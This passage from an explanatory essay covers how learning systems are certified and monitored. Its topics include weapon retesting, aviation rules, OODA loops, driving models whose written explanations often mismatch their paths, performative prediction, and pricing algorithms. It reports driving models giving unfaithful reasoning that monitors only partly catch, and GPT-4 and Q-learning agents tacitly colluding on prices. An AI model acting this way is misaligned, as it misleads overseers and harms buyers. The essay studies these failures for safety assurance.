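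The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites machine learning as an example of something that can change a system's operating state and so require retesting. The directive doesn't prohibit a weapon from learning in the field. But if every learned change that affects its operation requires a test, a weapon that learns during a mission would keep changing before anyone could test it. The workable approach is to collect data during the mission, train a new version at base and test it before the next deployment, which is much the same as how the FAA treats learned AI.

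Regression testing suits programmed changes better than learned ones. If a weapon passes 1,000 earlier scenarios again after an update, that is good evidence that it still behaves correctly in those scenarios. But learning can also change its behaviour in situations that the old tests left out because the old version handled them in an obvious way. Fixed software has this problem too, but a programmer usually knows which function an update has altered, whereas retraining can alter a network's response to almost any input.

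The directive can also require a new review when a weapon's software is unchanged but the military wants to use it somewhere else. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A variant of an approved weapon may need another review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered.

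No international rule specifically requires retesting a weapon that learns. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this duty covers existing weapons whose function has changed. The US is not a party to the protocol. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty.

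### Fixed versions in a changing world

The strongest practical reason for approving fixed versions is that evidence about one copy applies to the others. If an airline flies 100 aircraft with the same frozen model, engineers who find a fault in one can correct it in all of them, and each safe flight is evidence about the whole fleet. If each aircraft learns from its own flights, the airline soon has 100 different controllers, and a safe record for one is then weaker evidence about the other 99. After an accident, investigators could rerun the approved version of a fixed model, but for a learning system they would need a copy of the parameters from the moment of failure.

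Fixed versions also keep responsibility clear. The FAA holds the designer responsible for an AI system's performance, which is easier to justify when the designer has seen the version that failed. But a fault missed in testing is present in every aircraft using that version.

The main objection is that a system can become unsafe without changing. Suppose diagnostic software that stays fixed detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the people it flags are ill. If a public screening programme adopts the same software and only 1% of those screened have the disease, about 8% of the people it flags are ill. A doctor who still treats a positive result as a 50% chance of illness will be badly wrong, even though the software is the same.

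The braking filter on a wet road and the frozen drone controller under a strong push failed in the same way.

Regulators accept this point. The FAA requires developers of learned AI to consider the full range of conditions a product will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the manufacturer must address the consequences through the existing safety programme for aircraft in service. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and data drift after deployment.

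When monitoring finds a problem in a fixed system, the operator has to restrict the system's use or wait while the manufacturer collects data, trains a new version and gets it through assurance. This matters more when the surroundings change quickly. If a hospital buys a new scanner, it can send the images to a radiologist for three months while the manufacturer updates the software. But a pilot whose aircraft loses part of its tail needs a controller that already tolerates the damage or adapts to it within seconds.

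For slow changes, fixed versions with good monitoring and an approved plan for updates give most of the benefit of learning, and each version can still be tested before anyone depends on it. The case for learning in operation is strongest where change is too fast for that process and no fixed design can tolerate it. Even in that case, EASA's current rules give an aircraft designer no route to approval. The FAA leaves room for research but has not yet said what evidence would be enough.

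## Where analysis stage by stage breaks down

A system can be approved part by part only if its parts can be checked separately. The natural parts of a decision loop are its stages, but learning can make these so dependent on each other that checking each one proves little about the whole loop.

### What the division into stages offers

Take a warehouse robot that must never touch a person. Its engineers might make three promises:

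- **Sense.** The cameras report each person's position to within 0.5 m.
- **Decide.** If the reported positions are that accurate, the planned path stays at least 1 m from all of them.
- **Act.** The robot stays within 0.3 m of its planned path.

Together, these promises keep the robot at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 m from everyone. Engineers can also use each promise to decide what limit to set and what to monitor. If the robot hits someone, its logs should show which promise was broken, and so which team or supplier is responsible. A team can replace its own component without repeating the others' work.

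But each stage's guarantee has to hold whatever the other stages do. Suppose the camera team measured its 0.5 m figure on the routes the robot usually drives. If the planner then learns a shortcut through narrow aisles where shelves hide people, the cameras may miss someone, even though the camera system hasn't changed.

### Boyd's loop and its feedback

John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who devised the observe-orient-decide-act loop, thought of its stages as interdependent. According to Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, he first used the loop to explain why faster decisions win dogfights, then extended it to strategy. In the orientation stage, people interpret new information using their experience, culture and analysis. Boyd wrote that "orientation shapes observation, shapes decision, shapes action". Blaha, in *Interactive OODA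 Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, points out that the popular drawing of four boxes in a ring leaves out these influences. In Boyd's own diagram, observation receives feedback from every other stage.

Blaha proposes a machine version of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) for reasoning about autonomous systems. Raska expects future military systems to learn continuously during orientation, updating their models of the situation and the enemy. Learning would then change the stage that influences all the others.

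What a reconnaissance drone learns can distort what it later observes. Suppose equal numbers of vehicles are hidden in a wood and along a road, and the drone divides its search time according to where it has found vehicles before. By luck, six of its first ten finds are in the wood. It then spends 60% of its time there and makes about 60% of its finds there, so the data keep seeming to confirm a difference that doesn't exist. Testing the camera and the arithmetic separately would reveal no fault in either.

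Some weapons no longer have a separate stage in which a person decides. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that military AI is turning the loop into "predict-act", in which a prediction triggers action once its confidence passes a preset level. White's examples include the air-defence systems Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome. The human decision moves earlier, to when someone sets the conditions for firing, so a reviewer who looked for human control only during an engagement would miss it.

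### When both loops run at similar speeds

Engineers usually analyse a learning system by separating its timescales. They treat the slow adaptation loop as constant while they study the fast decision loop, then assume the decision loop has settled while they study adaptation. This method suits the research drone from Zurich fairly well, because the drone issues about 250 commands under each policy.

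The method can fail completely when the speeds are close. Consider a machine with two errors, *x* and *y*, and two controller settings:

- Setting A makes the new *x* twice the old *y*, and the new *y* zero.
- Setting B makes the new *y* twice the old *x*, and the new *x* zero.

Suppose both errors start at 1. Under setting A they become (2, 0) and then (0, 0). Setting B also removes them in two steps, so an engineer who tested each setting alone would approve both. But if an adaptation loop alternates between the settings at every step, the errors become (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16) and keep growing without limit. If the loop keeps each setting for at least two steps, the errors disappear.

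Whether adaptation is slow depends on how much the controller changes before the decision loop settles, not on how many updates it makes. At the F-15 network's 80 updates a second, a disturbance lasting two seconds would span 160 updates. If each update raised a gain by 0.01%, the total rise would be 1.6%, and an engineer could treat the gain as constant. If each raised it by 1%, the gain would end at almost five times its starting value.

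Designers can impose a separation by slowing the adaptation or requiring a wait after each change, but they have less control over other people's loops. The F-15's pilots adapted to the damage at the same time as the network. In combat, an opponent may interfere deliberately. Blaha describes a proposal to do this by changing the surroundings after an adversary acts and before it next observes, so that its new observations don't match what it expected.

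### Driving networks with no internal boundary

The warehouse robot's guarantees depend on a point where one stage passes its result to the next. An end-to-end driving model may have no such point. A single network is trained to turn camera images into a path, and nothing inside it has to correspond to a list of pedestrians that an engineer could check. If the car drives at someone, the error may be in detecting the person, predicting where they would walk, or choosing the path. With online learning, an update meant to improve vision in fog could also change the steering.

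Some models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, which seems to restore a boundary between stages. At each step, Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, produces a short explanation, such as slowing for a red light, and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 of these explanations.

The human reviewers judged 50 of the 150 explanations unreliable. In 43 of these, the explanation misdescribed the scene or made a claim that the images didn't support, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. The explanations were reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle and in 16 of 42 lane changes. In 26 of the 100 cases with a reliable explanation, the path didn't match it. Only 74 of the 150 pairs therefore had both a reliable explanation and a path that followed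 it. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes to cover many situations, so these results don't give the failure rate in ordinary driving.

Mismatches are still useful warnings. Seven of the 26 paths that did not match their explanations were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor that compares each path with the lanes on a map, because a car following a bend can otherwise seem to be changing lanes. The monitor flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but also gave many false alarms. It could not be expected to catch an unsafe path that matched its explanation.

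*DriveMA* (2026) trains a model to output a checkable "meta-action" after it receives the images and before it produces the path. *AutoE2E* (2026) leaves language out and argues that a reasoning trace helps an inspector only if someone has shown that it corresponds to the action.

A third approach puts the check outside the network. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) froze a driving planner called Drive-JEPA, which proposes 32 paths and scores them. A separate vision-language model lists facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. Fixed rules then remove any path that conflicts with those facts, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light. The system records the reason for each intervention, so an investigator can look it up.

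It is less clear whether the stated facts improve the driving. On a difficult test, the rules raised the planner's score by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Jain and colleagues also tested a control that changed the path in the same frames without using any facts. The rules scored 2.0 points higher than this control, a difference that could be due to chance. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the advantage grew to 3.6 points and was statistically significant. The weak part was the model that supplied the facts. It missed about a third of the red lights in real images.

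The design also lacks a fallback. If all 32 paths break a rule, the car follows the planner's original choice. A Simplex filter would brake instead, but it would need its own reliable information about where the obstacles are, and producing that information is a large part of what the end-to-end network replaced.

None of these driving models learns on the road. If one did, engineers would have to remeasure how well its explanations match its path after each update.

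### Acting in order to learn

In the early 1960s, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller's commands to an unfamiliar machine both move it and produce data about how it responds. He called this dual control. It complicates stage-by-stage analysis because the best action depends on what the system needs to learn.

Suppose a cart stands 1 m from its target, and nobody knows which way round its motor is wired. A command *u* changes the distance by +*u* or −*u*, with equal probability. The controller tries to minimise the squared distance after the next step, which on average is

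½(1 + *u*)² + ½(1 − *u*)² = 1 + *u*².

The best choice is *u* = 0, so the cart stays still. It learns nothing from this, so the same calculation gives the same answer at every later step. Over ten steps the squared distances add up to 10.

A test command of 0.1 slightly raises the average error on the first step, to 1.01, but reveals the wiring. The next command takes the cart to its target, so the total error stays at 1.01. In the version that never moves, the modelling stage correctly records even odds and the decision stage correctly minimises the expected error, so each stage would pass its own test.

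Engineers can design the stages separately without losing performance when they know a linear machine's equations, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Commands then have no effect on how uncertain the state estimate is, so sending test commands has no benefit. When the machine's own parameters are unknown, the ideal controller has to account for every future state of knowledge that each command could lead to, which takes too much computation for all but very small problems. In practice, engineers usually add modest test signals, as Åström suggested for the Rohrs counterexample.

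Safety limits make these tests less informative. Suppose the cart's position sensor has a typical error of 0.5 m in each measured movement. With test commands of 0.5, four tests identify the wiring with about a 2% chance of error. If a safety filter caps commands at 0.1, reaching the same error rate takes 100 tests. A monitor that flags unusual actions could also block the commands that would identify the wiring. The filter's designers therefore need to know what the learner must identify, and the learner's designers need to know which tests the filter will allow.

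### Models that change their own data

A model can also change its data without anyone intending a test. Suppose a repair company's software forecasts how long each job will take, and technicians tend to use the time they are given. A job takes 10 minutes plus a fraction *e* of the forecast. The company retrains the software on the recorded times, so

next estimate = 10 + *e* × last estimate.

Starting from 0 with *e* = 0.5, the estimates run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and approach 20. With *e* = 1.2, they run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep rising. The retraining software is the same in both cases and fits its data perfectly in each round.

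Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such retraining settles down. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θ(new) = arg min over θ of the average loss on *D*(θ(old)).

Their condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The number γ is the least curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best parameters. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

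ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the repair company, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is *e*, so the condition is *e* < 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses nearly the same example and shows that no stable point exists at the threshold. With *e* = 1, the company's estimate would rise by 10 minutes every round.

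Learning can converge to a bad result. At *e* = 0.5 the forecast settles at 20 minutes and is exactly right, so an accuracy monitor would show perfect performance. But the jobs took only 10 minutes when the forecast was zero. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest loss of any model, when each is measured on the data it produces.

The condition also assumes a smooth response and a strongly curved loss, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without that curvature, under a different assumption about how the data respond. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even slightly past the threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

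Abrupt responses to predictions can also keep retraining from settling. Suppose a school gives extra teaching to every pupil whose predicted chance of passing is below 50%, and in an extreme case all of those pupils pass and all the others fail. If the model predicts 0%, pupils get the extra teaching and pass, so retraining moves the prediction to 100%. Pupils then get no extra teaching and fail, so retraining moves it back to 0%. No single prediction is stable, because any prediction below 50% leads to passes and any other prediction leads to failures.

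Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, got around this with a random mixture of models. If the school picks at random between predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, half the pupils pass. The average squared error is 0.2601, while the best single prediction for the same data, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.01 of stable. They proved that such a mixture exists however the data change in response to the predictions. One can build it from the successive versions of any "no-regret" learner, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

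This gives an engineer a guarantee about the whole retraining loop without a model of the people in it. But the guarantee is only that no other single model would have fitted the resulting data much better, and whether each pupil gets extra teaching is still random.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. But technicians who have become used to 40-minute slots may not speed up when the company restores last year's forecasts. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model used so far, but a restored version may still behave differently than it used to. The same problem applies to coding models retrained on live use, because their users may have changed how they work.

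To find *e*, the company could lengthen the forecast by 5 minutes for a random half of its jobs. If those jobs then took 6 minutes longer than the rest, on average, *e* would be 1.2. Testing the software or the technicians alone could not give this number, because it measures how the technicians respond to the software's forecasts.

### Several learners at once

Engineers can analyse a single learner in a fixed environment. When the environment includes other learners, the group can develop behaviour that none of its members would show alone.

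Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much profit each price is likely to bring in each situation. After every sale period, the algorithm updates one entry:

*Q*(new) = (1 − α) *Q*(old) + α (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation)

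where α is the adaptation rate and δ the weight on future profit. The algorithms could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly), and the algorithms averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the first algorithm's overall profit.

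Such a reply keeps prices high because it makes undercutting less profitable than leaving the price alone. Suppose each seller earns 10 a period at the high price. A seller who undercuts earns 15 once, then 6 a period for five periods of low prices. The total over six periods is 45, compared with 60 at the high price. When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory, so that neither could respond to a price cut, profits fell close to the competitive level.

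A regulator who tested one algorithm against a rival with a fixed price would see it learn a profitable response, as intended. Calvano and colleagues note that no general theorem guarantees that such algorithms will settle into stable behavior when they learn against each other, because each one's environment changes as the other learns. Nearly all did settle, after an average of 850,000 periods at typical settings. Prices were predictably high, but the exact pattern of prices could not be predicted. In a representative set of 1,000 runs, the two identical algorithms ended at the same constant price in only 28%.

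Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents built on GPT-4 reached above-competitive prices within 300 periods, few enough that the result may be relevant to real markets. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agents carried what they learned in written notes and a record of past prices. One version of the instructions stressed long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to higher prices, although nothing in it would look suspicious to a compliance officer. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its prices rose. The main results also hold with GPT-5.2, according to a 2026 version of the paper.

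The effect depends on which agents are competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents in a similar market.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language-model agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller | 21% |
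| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Adding a third seller raised prices and adding a fifth nearly restored competition, so a test with two agents would have been a poor guide to markets with three or five. Keppo and colleagues conclude that some kinds of variety among agents protect buyers. Differences in model size did not, because the larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow.

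Field evidence points the same way. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted the software. An earlier working paper by the same authors estimated the rise at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so the study can't show whether the software had learned to avoid price cuts or followed a fixed rule. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also summarises evidence of price patterns that look collusive among automated sellers on Amazon.

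Fast interactions can do damage before anyone intervenes. White cites the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms helped erase roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. White fears a military equivalent, in which one side's system acts on a mistaken prediction and triggers an automatic response from the other side's. Each system could be working within the limits its own commanders had approved.

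### Drawing the outer loops

One reply is that these failures come from leaving parts out of the diagram. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that starts from the whole system, called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, and its diagrams can include managers, users and regulators as well as machines:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
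2. They draw every controller, what it controls, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, they ask how it could be dangerous: if it is missing, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. They look for causes, including a controller's mistaken model of what it controls.

For the repair company, the diagram would show that the retraining software sets the forecast, the forecast influences the technicians, and their recorded times go back into the software. By asking when a longer forecast would be wrong, the company would identify the runaway case, in which jobs took longer only because the last forecast was longer. It could then withhold forecasts from a small random group of jobs and compare the other jobs with them.

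| Difficulty | What the wider diagram contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loops at similar speeds | Both loops, and the question of badly timed updates | Whether the loops are stable together |
| End-to-end networks | Places for checks and fallbacks around the network | Where inside the network an error began |
| Acting in order to learn | Tests as commands with their own hazards | How large a test is worth its risk |
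| Models that change their data | The path from decisions back to training data | How strong the effect is |
| Several learners | The other learners, if the analysts know of them | What behaviour they will settle into |

The method helps most with models that change their own data, because there analysts usually go wrong by overlooking a connection. Once they have drawn the connection, they can measure its strength with an experiment. For loops that run at similar speeds, engineers would see from the diagram that they need to study the two-setting machine as a whole, but they would have to do a calculation to find that its errors double at every step.

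Stage-by-stage analysis is less useful for an end-to-end network, whose model of its surroundings is spread across its weights. An analyst can ask how the network represented the scene before an accident, but Alpamayo's written explanations show how unreliable the available answer can be. When learning systems compete, the analyst often lacks authority over all of them. A petrol station's owner can include a rival's software in a diagram but can't inspect it or limit what it learns. A competition authority could require information from both businesses, but would still need simulations or market data to find out how their systems behave together.

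The diagram must also stay accurate while the system runs. An agent that retrains the model it runs on creates a path from its output to its weights that the analysts may not have included in the diagram.
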